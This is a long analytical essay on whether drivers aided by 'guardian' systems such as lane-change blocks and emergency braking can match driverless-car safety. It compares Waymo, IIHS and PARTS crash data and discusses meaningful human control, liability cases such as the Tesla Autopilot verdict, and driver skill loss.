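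Boeing's repair could serve as a model for a lane-change block. The software now compares both sensors and does nothing if they disagree. It acts once, does not start again after the pilot has countered it, and can never push harder than the pilot can pull. A block that stiffened the wheel again each time the driver pushed through would repeat the error that killed the passengers in 2018. So would an override that needed a button, because the drivers in Mok and colleagues' simulator reached for the wheel.

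The hard limits and the F-16's system transfer less easily to cars, for the reason Toyota gave when it compared cars with jets. Traffic moves, unlike the ground on an F-16's map, so a car's false interventions will be more frequent and harder to test for. Airline pilots also practise failures in simulators every year, whereas the best comparison for car owners is people who read two pages of instructions and crashed in 26 of 168 attempts.

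The largest difference between aircraft and cars is time. Bhardwaj and colleagues note that people and automation in aircraft are especially prone to mistakes when control passes between them. Pilots are professionals and have minutes to respond; the shorter of the two MAX flights lasted about six. A driver who disagrees with a block has a fraction of a second, which is too little time to diagnose the problem, so the only useful override is the movement the driver is already making with the wheel.

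## Is a driver with a guardian system as safe as a driverless car?

Gill Pratt argued that saving lives is no reason to remove the driver, because software good enough to drive by itself could supervise a human driver instead. Researchers can test part of that argument with crash statistics.

A guardian system makes a driver as safe as a driverless car only if it prevents at least as large a share of human drivers' injury crashes per mile as the driverless car avoids. Waymo's current figure for its driverless cars is 82%. A guardian system that prevented half of these crashes would be remarkable, but it would still leave 50 of every 100, compared with 18 for driverless cars over the same distance.

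The share of crashes the guardian has to prevent also depends on the driver. For someone who crashes k times as often as average, it is 1 − (1 − r)/k. With r at 82%, that is 64% for a careful driver who crashes half as often as average, and 96% for a dangerous one who crashes five times as often as average.

### What today's interventions prevent

PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers and NHTSA pool data, has measured the effects of emergency braking and lane keeping. Its *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025) matches the equipment of 98 million American cars with police crash reports from 16 states. Police reports don't show how far each car had driven, so the researchers estimated exposure from crashes that the system could not have influenced. For example, if cars with emergency braking make up 40% of the vehicles in those control crashes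 but only 25% of the vehicles that ran into the car ahead, the odds halve from 40:60 to 25:75, so the system appears to prevent half of such crashes.

| System | Crash type | All crashes | Moderate injury or worse | Serious injury or death |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency braking | Running into the vehicle ahead | 49% | 55% | 42% |
| Pedestrian emergency braking | Hitting a pedestrian or cyclist | 8.5% (injury crashes only) | 8% | 10% |
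| Lane departure warning alone | Leaving the road | No clear effect | No clear effect | No clear effect |
| Warning and lane keeping | Leaving the road | 5% | 9% | No clear effect |
| Warning, lane keeping and lane centring | Leaving the road | 4% | 11% | 12% |

Two methods support the figure for emergency braking. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025), a smaller study that used the mileage of individual cars, found a 50% reduction, compared with 48% by the crash-based method, according to NHTSA's programme summary, *PARTS*. Emergency braking has also improved, from a 46% reduction in cars of model years 2015 to 2017 to 52% in those of 2021 to 2023. It is less effective against the worst crashes, and PARTS suggests that high speeds and impaired drivers may be part of the reason.

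Electronic stability control has a longer record, and American researchers credit it with preventing about half of fatal single-vehicle crashes. Warnings about a vehicle in the blind spot seem to prevent roughly one lane-change crash in seven. Steering that resists the lane change is harder to evaluate. PARTS left sideswipes out of its lane-keeping study because it could not tell which of the two cars had left its lane first, and a study of lane-change blocking that used the same records would have the same problem.

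Drivers can also switch these systems off. PARTS records which systems each car left the factory with, but not whether they were on when it crashed, so its percentages already include the effect of drivers who had turned theirs off. American researchers who checked cars at dealerships around 2016 found front crash prevention on in 93% of them, but lane departure systems on in only about half. In a later check, nearly nine in ten cars had the lane systems on. If half of drivers switch a guardian system off, it cannot prevent more than about half of all crashes, even if it never fails. If 87% leave it on, it would have to prevent 94% of their crashes to reach 82% overall.

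### How often driverless cars crash

Most operators of driverless cars don't publish their mileage, so nearly all the evidence concerns Waymo. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction |
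|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% |

The last row is based on about 3 crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. All the figures include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

The human crash rates come from police reports and traffic counts. Waymo includes only passenger vehicles, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It also counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two people drive 100 miles each and then collide, that is one crash per 200 miles but one crashed vehicle per 100 miles. The second rate is the better comparison for a driverless fleet that collides with other people's cars.

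Waymo also raises the human crash rate to account for the 32% of injury crashes that it assumes are never reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate would be 74% lower instead of 82% lower.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers, took another approach to the same problem. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the reports that driverless car companies must send to NHTSA about even trivial contacts, and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each incident to the police. Only 22% of the 736 crashes in their sample met that standard, and 64 of those involved a Waymo with nobody at the wheel.

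IIHS counted 1.28 Waymo crashes per million miles over about 50 million miles up to the end of 2024, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas. Waymo's injury crash rate was 81% lower, almost exactly the company's own figure, although IIHS counted fewer injury crashes than Waymo did for both its cars and human drivers. Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower in Phoenix and 71% lower in Los Angeles, but only 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was slightly higher than the human rate, though over very few miles.

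Insurance claims are a third check, and they don't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% when compared with people driving the newest cars, which usually have modern driver assistance.

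That comparison comes closest to testing Pratt's argument with real cars. If Waymo's injury claims are 8% of the average driver's and 10% of those for drivers of the newest cars, then drivers of the newest cars have about 20% fewer claims than average. Some of that reduction must come from the drivers themselves and from other features of new cars, so the assistance systems now on sale prevent perhaps a fifth of injury claims at most, while driverless cars prevent about nine tenths.

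### Disputes over the comparison

The insurance industry is not fully persuaded. Washington (2026) reports in *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments* that the insurers' trade association NAMIC wants credible data on the frequency, severity, causes and repair costs of claims before its members price automated miles differently. Hughes (2026) is more sceptical in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, and complains that crash data on automated cars is much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. The IIHS researchers agree that the data is hard to sort. They had to reduce 1,692 records to 977 separate incidents before they could start their analysis, and they call their method unsustainable as fleets grow.

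Adjustments like these can change a result a great deal. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* examines one manufacturer's claim that its more automated mode had a 43% lower crash rate, and puts the difference at only 10% after adjustment. Waymo's advantage is larger and has held up under several methods of analysis, so it is unlikely to shrink as much, though the comparison still has gaps.

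The most important limitation for lane-change blocks is that neither Waymo's figures nor those of IIHS cover freeways. Quartz (2026) reports the objection that the cars drive only on urban roads mapped in advance. Of the human drivers' police-reported crashes that IIHS examined, 22% happened on interstates and freeways. Almost half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 mph (40 km/h) or less, compared with 8% of the human drivers' crashes. Nobody yet knows r for fast freeway driving, where the lane-change example that usually introduces this subject takes place.

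Weather and time of day are smaller problems. Waymo's cars and the human drivers it uses for comparison both drive in cities that get hardly any snow, so the result is fair for those cities but is weak evidence about Minnesota. Human crash rates are higher late at night, but the benchmark cannot be adjusted for that because its traffic counts are annual averages.

Injury figures make driverless cars look safer than their driving justifies, because some of the cars are empty. About half of the Waymos in the IIHS sample had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. Jang (2026) tried to measure this effect in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, a study of crash reports from all American operators of automated driving systems. Among crashes serious enough to compare, 28% of those involving driverless cars injured somebody, against 66% of those involving human drivers. When Jang counted only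 driverless cars with people inside, the share rose to 44%, so empty cars explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that airbags deploy whether or not anybody is inside, and that its reduction in airbag crashes is just as large. That answers most of the objection to the 82%, but the objection still applies to comparisons of how badly people were hurt.

Deaths are still too rare to compare. The human drivers in the IIHS study were involved in about 0.022 fatal crashes per million miles, so 50 million miles would be expected to produce about one. Waymo had none over that distance, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would also have had none about one time in three. Even at 271 million miles, Waymo does not report deaths separately because it expects no statistically significant result.

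The human benchmark also includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That is the right comparison for judging how a driverless fleet affects safety on a city's roads, but it makes the driverless car look safer than a comparison with sober, attentive drivers would. Waymo acknowledges that it has no mileage data for sober, attentive drivers.

### Serious incidents in 2025 and 2026

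A driverless car can have a low crash rate and still mishandle some situations. Waymos have repeatedly driven past school buses that had stopped with their lights flashing and stop arms out. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025, but according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the incidents reported to NHTSA came after Waymo said the fix was in place. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA's query covers 2,895 vehicles.

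On 12 January 2026, a Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly replied that they were not, and the car drove on, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Nobody was hurt, so the incident does not appear in any crash rate. A guardian system would not have helped either, since no collision was imminent and a human driver would still be responsible for obeying the bus's signals.

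Eleven days later, a Waymo in Santa Monica hit a child who had run into the road from behind a tall SUV near a primary school. The car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph (27 to 10 km/h) before contact, and the child had minor injuries, according to Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*. In Waymo's model, an attentive human driver in the same position would have hit the child at 14 mph. Waymo benefits from a high estimate, but a lower impact speed for its car is plausible because software can start braking sooner than a person.

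A driverless car cannot avoid some crashes. On 16 November 2026, a car travelling at speed in Phoenix hit a Waymo that was standing at an intersection and pushed it into another Waymo. Three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries, according to The Machine Record's *A four-vehicle crash involving two Waymo robotaxis*. A guardian system in the standing car could not have prevented the crash either, but one in the car that hit it might have.

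### Which crashes make up the difference

Waymo's 82% is an average over very different kinds of crash. Its injury-crash figures for the 271 million miles show which kinds account for the advantage.

| Type of injury crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| At an intersection, with another vehicle | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front to rear | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
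| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Sideways contact with another vehicle | 68 | 12 | 82% |
| Cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Motorcycle | 43 | 8 | 82% |

Human drivers would have had about 1,020 injury crashes of all types, including a few that the table leaves out. The systems on sale today would prevent roughly 67 of these, or about 7%, while Waymo avoided 841. Emergency braking would prevent about 46, if the car struck the vehicle ahead in half of the front-to-rear crashes and braking prevents 55% of those. Pedestrian braking would prevent 8.5% of crashes with pedestrians and cyclists, or about 13, and lane keeping would prevent 11% of single-vehicle crashes, or about 8.

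A lane-change block that prevented every sideways collision would add 68 crashes to the number prevented and bring the total to 13%. The real gain would be smaller because the other car moved over in many of those collisions. The estimate also leaves out stability control and assumes that none of the human drivers already had these systems, but even a generous correction would leave the total far below 82%.

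Current assistance barely affects crashes at intersections, the largest group. Pratt's Guardian could have done more, because it was supposed to see and predict as well as a driverless car, but nobody has crash data on such a system. Tesla's Automatic Collision Evasion, the closest system on public roads, is three months old and does not intervene in most of the situations in the table. So the statistics do not refute Pratt, but they show how much better a guardian would have to be than any system measured so far.

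### What a last-moment system inherits

Even with a driverless car's sensors, a guardian inherits the speed, gap and position that the driver chose.

The Santa Monica crash shows how much speed alone can affect the outcome. The Waymo braked from 17 to 6 mph, which takes only about 3 metres at 8 m/s². Suppose a person had been driving at 25 mph (40 km/h) and a guardian had braked just as hard over the same 3 metres. Braking at a given rate over a fixed distance removes a fixed amount from the square of the speed, so the impact speed would have been √(25² − 17² + 6²), or about 19 mph. Even with a perfect reaction from the guardian, the car would have hit the child three times as fast as the Waymo did. The real impact speed would have been higher still, since a faster car also covers more ground before its brakes take effect.

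The gap to the car ahead works the same way. Suppose two cars are travelling at 72 km/h, 10 metres apart, and the one in front brakes at 8 m/s². The guardian in the car behind starts braking after 0.3 seconds, but worn tyres limit it to 6 m/s², so it hits the car in front at about 24 km/h. With a gap of 15 metres, it would have stopped in time. A driverless car can always keep those 5 extra metres, with almost no drawback.

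Rear-end crashes are the only type for which the statistics allow a direct comparison. Emergency braking, which acts at the last moment, prevents about half of the crashes in which a car hits the one ahead. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of such crashes was 91% lower than that of human drivers. That figure is based on only two crashes, so the true reduction could be as low as 63%. Waymo also has better sensors than an ordinary car. Some of the difference probably comes from Waymo keeping a longer gap, but these data cannot show how much.

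Jang's study supports the same conclusion. In rear-end crashes above a set severity, human-driven cars strike the car ahead as often as another car strikes them. Driverless cars do the striking about an eighth as often. Single-vehicle crashes and crashes in which one car turns across another's path also make up a smaller share of driverless cars' crashes. In same-direction sideswipes, the driverless car was standing still at impact in 65% of cases, against 6% for human-driven cars. This could be because driverless cars seldom start risky lane changes, or because they spend a lot of time in queues. Jang's method compares the mix of crashes, not their number, so it can only suggest that driverless cars avoid trouble early.

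Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, replacing one of the drivers with its software. When the software replaced the driver who had started the conflict, it avoided every crash. When it replaced the other driver, it avoided 82%. Waymo was again testing its own software, but the gap between the two results is still useful. A driver who runs a red light starts a conflict that the software would never have started, and a guardian in that driver's car would step in only after the driver had decided to go.

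Bad road surfaces make late intervention harder still. PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026) found that cars with emergency braking make up an unusually large share of the cars that hit the one ahead when the road is curved or wintry, or when the driver is older. The study could not establish causes, but longer stopping distances may explain the winter result. A car at 50 km/h stops in about 12 metres when braking at 8 m/s² and in about 32 metres at 3 m/s², a typical figure for snow. A system that waits until the last moment has to detect which rate the road allows, and a driver who has not slowed down for the snow may leave it too little room even if it does.

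A guardian may also change how people drive. Carscoops' *Self-Driving Tech Was Supposed To Be Safer* describes drivers who use Tesla's supervised self-driving to make up for their weaknesses. One of them, a 72-year-old who struggles to see at night, says the car kept her from hitting a pedestrian. That software is not a guardian system, but drivers could come to rely on a guardian in the same way. If people with poor night vision drive more after dark because they have a guardian, h rises, and the guardian has to prevent more crashes to keep the total the same.

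### What could close the gap

A guardian could correct the driver early, like the gradual filter in the racing simulator, for example by keeping a minimum gap to the car ahead or blocking a turn across traffic when there is too little time to make it. This would take away the driver's choice of how much margin to keep. If a driver tried to follow at 10 metres, the car would drop back to 15, and other drivers would sometimes pull into the gap. Early correction would also produce more false blocks, because most drivers who follow too closely on a given day don't crash.

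Limiting speed would give the guardian more room in every emergency. In the Santa Monica example, a limiter set to 17 mph would have slowed the human-driven car to the driverless car's speed. But the legal limit is usually too fast beside a row of parked SUVs at school time. To match a driverless car, the limiter would have to choose a speed for the situation and hold the driver to it, which Europe's intelligent speed assistance does not do.

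A car that refuses to drive when the driver is impaired would help with the crashes where late intervention helps least, if PARTS is right about why emergency braking prevents a smaller share of fatal crashes. But no other measure restricts a driver so much based on one judgement. A sober person whom the sensors misjudge could be unable to drive to hospital.

Combined with the other two measures, a guardian could match Waymo while preventing a smaller share of crashes itself. As an invented example, suppose sensible speeds prevent 25% of injury crashes and refusing impaired drivers prevents 20% of the rest, leaving 0.75 × 0.80, or 60%. A guardian that prevented 70% of the remaining crashes would leave 18% of the original total, the same as Waymo. Without the other measures, it would have to prevent 82%.

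| Speed limiting | Refusing impaired drivers | Share the guardian must then prevent |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 82% |
| Yes | No | 76% |
| No | Yes | 78% |
| Yes | Yes | 70% |

The measures probably overlap, since drunk drivers also speed, so the real figure in the last row would be somewhat higher. Still, 70% is well above the roughly 50% that emergency braking achieves in the type of crash it handles best. On these numbers, a driver with a guardian could be nearly as safe as a driverless car only by giving up some control over speed and distance on every trip, as well as the ability to steer into an occupied lane.

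## What remains of manual driving when the car can refuse

A guardian system could match a driverless car only by also controlling speed and following distance, which raises the question of how much control a person can give up and still be driving. The answer could depend on how many of the driver's commands the car carries out unchanged, whether the driver still chooses the route, pace and manner of driving, or whether the driver can fairly be held responsible for the result.

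### Commands and choices

A lane-change block takes away very little manual driving if we count only the commands the car refuses. At the rates assumed earlier, about 11 blocks in 10,000 lane changes, a driver who changes lanes 20 times a day meets about 8 blocks a year. If each lasts two seconds, the car blocks the driver for 16 seconds in perhaps 300 hours of driving.

This measure is easy to apply, but it doesn't account for when the car refuses. The Princeton racing drivers felt in control despite frequent small corrections. A hard block might act for only 16 seconds a year, but those seconds could include the moment the driver tries to swerve away from Inagaki's tanker.

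Blocking an unsafe lane change leaves the driver nearly all their choices, although a driver blocked just before an exit may have to take the next one. A safety system that also set the speed and following distance would leave the driver the choice of route but take over much of the rest. Choosing the route is weak evidence that someone is driving, since taxi passengers do that too. Drivers, unlike passengers, decide when to overtake, how much room to give a cyclist and whether to let another car merge. Manual driving shrinks as safety systems take over more of these decisions.

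### Answering for the result

The most developed account of fair responsibility comes from the debate over autonomous weapons. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argue that a person who is present and can influence a machine does not necessarily control it. They set two conditions for meaningful control and apply them briefly to automated driving.

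Their tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the relevant facts. A block meets the second part if it acts when the next lane is occupied and would not have acted had the lane been empty. They show how a system can fail this part with the example of software that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies correctly because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have called a husky in snow a wolf. A block that reacts to guardrails instead of an occupied lane could likewise pass many tests for the wrong reason.

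The tracking condition leaves open whose reasons the system must follow, as long as they are human. The reasons of designers or lawmakers can be enough, so a car that refuses its driver, or has no driver at all, can still be under meaningful human control. The condition therefore can't show that manual driving survives, though it can show when a refusal is unjustified. A block that traps a driver behind the tanker fails the condition because the block's purpose, preventing a crash, is also the reason to swerve.

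Under the tracing condition, at least one person must understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. Control fails when no one person has both kinds of understanding. For example, engineers may know that a block misses fast cars coming from behind but expect the driver to look for them, while the driver may accept responsibility but expect the block to catch everything.

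Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also discuss aircraft that swerve automatically to avoid each other. Pilots normally defer to the system but can overrule it, and they have a duty to check beforehand that it will let them do what they ought to. Designers have a duty to make that check possible. A driver can hardly check a lane-change block, because the obvious test is to steer towards another car.

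| Car | Commands that reach the wheels | Pace and manner | Can the driver fairly answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft lane-change block | All, with extra effort | Driver's choice | Yes, if there was time to understand the resistance |
| Hard lane-change block | All except during a block | Driver's choice | Yes, except for the effects of a block |
| Guardian that also sets speed and gap | Many changed | Largely the car's choice | Only for the choices it leaves |
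| Supervised self-driving | Few or none | Largely the car's choice | Doubtful if attention has lapsed |

People may blame the driver even when the driver cannot fairly be held responsible. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares such a person to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the human operator takes the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

Elish's road example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. Its software failed to recognise the pedestrian correctly, and the car's built-in Volvo safety features were off whenever Uber's software was driving. But attention quickly turned to the safety driver, who had been looking down. Prosecutors did not charge Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

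A soft block could put more blame on a driver than a hard one. After a crash with a hard block, the driver can show that turning the wheel had no effect, but with a soft block the manufacturer can answer that the driver was free to push harder. The Michigan drivers with the stiff wheel had that freedom, and most of them still couldn't stop a needless swerve in time.

### When the block is wrong

A car might block a driver's swerve around a fallen ladder and hit the ladder, or brake for a shadow and be hit from behind. The closest court cases concern false braking, and most were about whether owners had bought a defective car.

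American owners have had little success suing over automatic braking. Just Auto reports that a federal appeals court in Cincinnati broke up ten class actions over Nissan's emergency braking, noting that some of the drivers may never have experienced a sudden stop. In a separate class action, a jury found for Honda, which argued that an imperfect system is not necessarily defective and that its manuals listed the system's limits. In Germany, however, a court called a Tesla's system defective and ordered a repair after a court-appointed expert experienced the same false braking as the owner, according to Carscoops.

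None of these rulings settles who pays for an injury. A Hamburg court came closer in September 2022. A driver had overtaken a lorry, pulled in and braked hard for no compelling reason, and a following vehicle hit the car. Deutscher Anwaltverein, the German bar association, reports that the court put 70% of the liability on the driver. If software had braked, the vehicle's keeper could still have been liable, because German law does not require the keeper to be at fault. The keeper's insurer could then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

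Anyone who blames the car has to show what its sensors detected. Slavik (2025), in *Products-liability defects in collision-mitigation systems*, advises lawyers for injured people to secure the car and its data as early as possible. A new EU directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, will help claimants by treating software as a product and letting courts order manufacturers to disclose evidence. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects people from prosecution for how a car drives itself, but this protection does not cover people using a guardian system, because they are still driving.

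Blaming the driver for a hard block would be unfair even if a law allowed it. Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin (2014), in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles*, argue that a state defames people when it blames them for a death they never had a real chance to prevent. Their argument is about self-driving cars, but it applies equally to a driver whose steering wheel has stopped working.

They also describe a way to compensate victims without blaming anyone, in which all users share the cost through a tax or compulsory insurance. For guardian systems, manufacturers would need to pay more when their systems make more false blocks, or they would have less reason to reduce them.

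### When the car lets the crash happen

A manufacturer can be sued when its system misses a hazard, and sometimes for leaving the system out. Insurance Journal (2022) reports that a four-year-old girl died when a Jeep ran into the back of her mother's car in Phoenix. The Arizona Supreme Court let her family sue over the Jeep's lack of automatic braking, which the manufacturer sold as an option. The court rejected the argument that NHTSA's decision not to require the equipment ruled out the claim, but the family still had to prove its case.

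A missed hazard led to a much larger award in a case about Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system. The US District Court for the Southern District of Florida set out the facts in its *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Model S in Key Largo and pressed the accelerator, taking the car from the cruise control's 45 mph limit to 62 mph. He then dropped his phone and reached for it. The car detected a stop sign, a pedestrian and a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, but it neither sounded a warning nor braked. It hit the Tahoe, which struck and killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo.

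Autopilot switched itself off about 1.65 seconds before the impact. At a steady 62 mph (100 km/h), the car would then have been about 46 metres away, and full braking at 9 m/s² takes about 43 metres. Software that braked at that instant could just have stopped the car in time, but a driver reaching for a phone could not have braked soon enough. The two sides disputed whether McGee's foot on the accelerator had disabled the emergency braking.

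McGee's case shows how tracing fails. He knew watching the road was his job, but he believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. Under Florida law, it was enough for the plaintiffs to show that a reasonable consumer would have expected the car to warn or brake in time. They did not have to prove that a safer design existed.

In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% at fault and Tesla 33%, according to Clyde & Co's *Latest Verdict Against Autonomous Vehicle Manufacturer Will Embolden Plaintiffs with Similar Claims* (2025). McGee had already settled. Tesla owed $243 million, about $200 million of it in punitive damages. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict.

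Tesla has appealed, and in November 2026 it was still arguing that the driver's recklessness caused the crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' trade association supports the appeal, arguing that the verdict punishes carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). That defence is reasonable for cruise control but much weaker for a guardian system, whose purpose is to prevent crashes that drivers would otherwise cause.

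Juries also differ. Clyde & Co notes that a Californian jury cleared Tesla after a Model S on Autopilot swerved into a central barrier. Slavik, who represents plaintiffs, lists manufacturers' usual defences, including that the driver is responsible and that the manual disclosed the system's limits. He replies that buyers may rely on promises in the advertising. Some states also require proof that a safer design was feasible.

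Missed hazards have cost manufacturers far more than false braking has. If that continues, a carmaker worried about lawsuits will prefer a system that blocks too often, since most drivers whose safe lane changes are blocked have no injury to sue over.

### When the driver pushes through a correct block

A driver who overpowers a correct block and hits the car alongside is in the weakest legal position. The car may have recorded the other vehicle, the warning and the force on the wheel, so a court could easily find negligence, and a prosecutor could argue recklessness. No court appears to have ruled on such a case yet. The closest parallel is the case of McGee, who overrode a speed setting and was assigned two thirds of the blame.

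The driver might reply that the push was a reflex. The manufacturer could then share the fault for making the override too easy, as French investigators complained after the Paris crash. In Europe, the manufacturer can point out that Regulation 79 limits the force needed to override to 50 newtons, and that under the new EU directive it isn't liable for defects that result from obeying mandatory rules. The American standard for emergency braking doesn't require an override, so a jury there could ask why the manufacturer provided one.

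A fair rule would assign responsibility to whoever had control. The manufacturer would be responsible for harm caused by the car's refusal, and the driver for harm caused by anything the car left to them. A driver who overrode a correct block would be at fault only if they had time to understand what the car was doing.

### Drivers who expect to be saved

Most evidence on skill loss concerns people who supervise automation. *Keeping the Driver in the Loop*, a review of that research by Banks, Shaw and Large, reports that drivers of partly automated cars take 1.2 to 15 seconds to respond to an emergency and can need 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again. Before a fatal Autopilot crash in Florida in 2016, the car detected the driver's hands on the wheel for only 25 seconds of a 37-minute trip.

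*Meaningful Human Control over Automated Driving Systems* describes how automation requires people who have learned to handle a car to supervise it instead. A guardian system avoids most of this problem by having the person drive while the system supervises, as Pratt pointed out. The habit drivers are most at risk of losing is checking for other traffic themselves. In a survey that the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety published in 2018, a quarter of the drivers who often used blind-spot monitoring or similar alerts were comfortable relying on them without looking over their shoulder.

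Drivers may also take more risks. In a Munich trial in the 1980s, taxis with antilock brakes had about as many crashes as taxis without them, and the drivers with antilock brakes drove less cautiously. But electronic stability control greatly reduced fatal crashes. A plausible reason for the difference is that drivers can feel antilock brakes working and learn to exploit them, whereas most seldom notice stability control. If so, a system that rarely intervenes should encourage less risk-taking than one that constantly corrects the driver.

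Warnings alone may not stop drivers from relying too much on automation. McGee's Tesla locked him out of Autopilot for inattention 23 times in the three months he owned it. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed Autopilot. Suryana (2026) proposes in *Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* that operators keep feeling responsible only while they continuously perceive the situation as potentially hazardous. That proposition is about automated driving, but a guardian system that hid every near miss could also make drivers feel less responsible.

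The natural reply is that skill matters less if the car catches the error. Suppose a guardian prevents 95% of the crashes that drivers would otherwise cause. Drivers would have to make 20 times as many dangerous errors before they were worse off than without it. The reply weakens when the system does not work everywhere. If it is unavailable for a share q of driving, prevents a share d of crashes elsewhere, and drivers come to make m times as many errors, the share of crashes left is

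m·[(1 − q)(1 − d) + q]

| Share of driving without protection | Crashes left per 100, errors unchanged | Crashes left per 100, errors doubled | Increase in errors that cancels the benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 10 | 20 times |
| 5% | 10 | 20 | 10 times |
| 20% | 24 | 48 | 4 times |

With 5% of driving unprotected, about half the remaining crashes happen in that 5%. The true share would probably be higher, because snow, heavy rain and blocked sensors make driving more dangerous as well as disabling the system. The guardian is still worth having in every row of the table, so the table supports the reply on average, but not for a driver who has just lost protection.

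In 2009, Air France Flight 447 crashed after its computers returned control to the crew. Ice had blocked the airspeed sensors, and the computers had also removed the Airbus's usual protection against stalling. One of the pilots pulled the nose up, which stalled the aircraft, and all 228 people on board died. Elish notes that the two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus aircraft, where they monitored more than they flew. She also notes that American regulations still hold the pilot in command directly responsible, although computers now share control.

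Skill therefore matters most when a sensor fails or conditions exceed the design limits, though it also matters when someone borrows an older car. If the blocking system fails, the car should warn the driver at once and could limit its speed until the sensors recover. After a correct block, it could show the driver what was in the blind spot. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also call for new training and licensing. Half an hour of practice made a large difference at Tsukuba.

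### How manual driving could shrink without a ban

Governments could reserve roads or hours for automated vehicles. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest separate lanes for cars that can't yet deal safely with other road users. In March 2025, Japan began giving automated trucks priority in one lane along about 100 kilometres of the Shin-Tomei Expressway, on weekday nights only. San Francisco closed part of Market Street to private cars in 2020, then admitted Waymo's cars and some chauffeur-driven cars in 2025. Neither measure excludes drivers for being human. Limits on hours already exist in American states that restrict teenagers' driving at night, and a state could relax them for a teenager whose car has a guardian.

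Moving manual driving to tracks has made the least progress. Tracks serve enthusiasts who pay by the day, and ordinary car insurance often excludes track driving. But tracks offer a model for switching off a system that can overrule the driver. Nissan designed the Japanese version of its GT-R sports car to lift its speed limiter when satellite positioning places it at an approved circuit.

Insurance prices are a stronger pressure. In January 2026, the American insurer Lemonade began offering Tesla owners in Arizona insurance that costs about half as much per mile with the supervised self-driving software on as it does when they drive manually. The evidence for such a discount is disputed. Axios' *Tesla Autopilot verdict sends a chill across the industry* (2025) reports that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found little evidence that partial automation prevents crashes, while emergency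 braking and blind-spot warnings have proven benefits. On that evidence, insurers have more reason to discount systems that block unsafe moves than supervised self-driving.

Cheap driverless travel won't necessarily make manual driving more expensive. Insurance premiums depend on the claims of the people who still drive, so much depends on who gives up driving first. In the earlier example, 10 of 100 drivers cause half of the 100 deaths. If those 10 switch to driverless cars, the average risk among the remaining drivers falls by 44%. If half of the 90 careful drivers switch instead, it rises by 36%.

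Carmakers could also stop fitting steering wheels. In 2022, American regulators changed their rules on protecting occupants to allow for vehicles without manual controls, though a vehicle that cannot meet the other standards still needs an exemption. Zoox, Amazon's driverless taxi company, has carried passengers in Las Vegas since September 2025 in vehicles with no steering wheel. In February 2026, Tesla built its first production Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals. Both vehicles are designed as taxis, and almost every car for private buyers still has a steering wheel.

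Manual driving could become rare without being banned, as manual gearboxes have in the United States. Fewer than 2% of new cars there have one, because most buyers stopped asking for them and carmakers stopped offering them. A steering wheel could likewise become an expensive option long before any legislature votes on a ban.
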